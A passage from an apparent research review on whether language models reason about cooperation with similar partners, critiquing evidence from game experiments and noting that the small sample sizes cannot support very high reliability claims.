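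A model that recognises the game may repeat a textbook answer instead of working out what its partner will do. Several models changed their choices when the payoffs changed, which suggests they were doing more than that, at least when they were told how similar their partner was to them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's results with disguised code also suggest real analysis, although a model could still recognise a famous strategy from the structure of the code.

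In real dealings, an agent has no reliable figure for how likely its partner is to cooperate. If it learns from experience, it may overlook the rare events that matter. *Machine-Learning to Trust* (Spiegler, 2025) shows mathematically that learners that prefer simple models may group rare responses to defection with common behaviour, and so lose their reason to cooperate.

The experiments are also far too small to support a claim of 99.999 per cent reliability. Ten cooperative answers at one setting, like ten clean jobs, are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26 per cent. Kundu and colleagues add that later models may not behave the same way, especially if they evaluate the source of a similarity score more critically.
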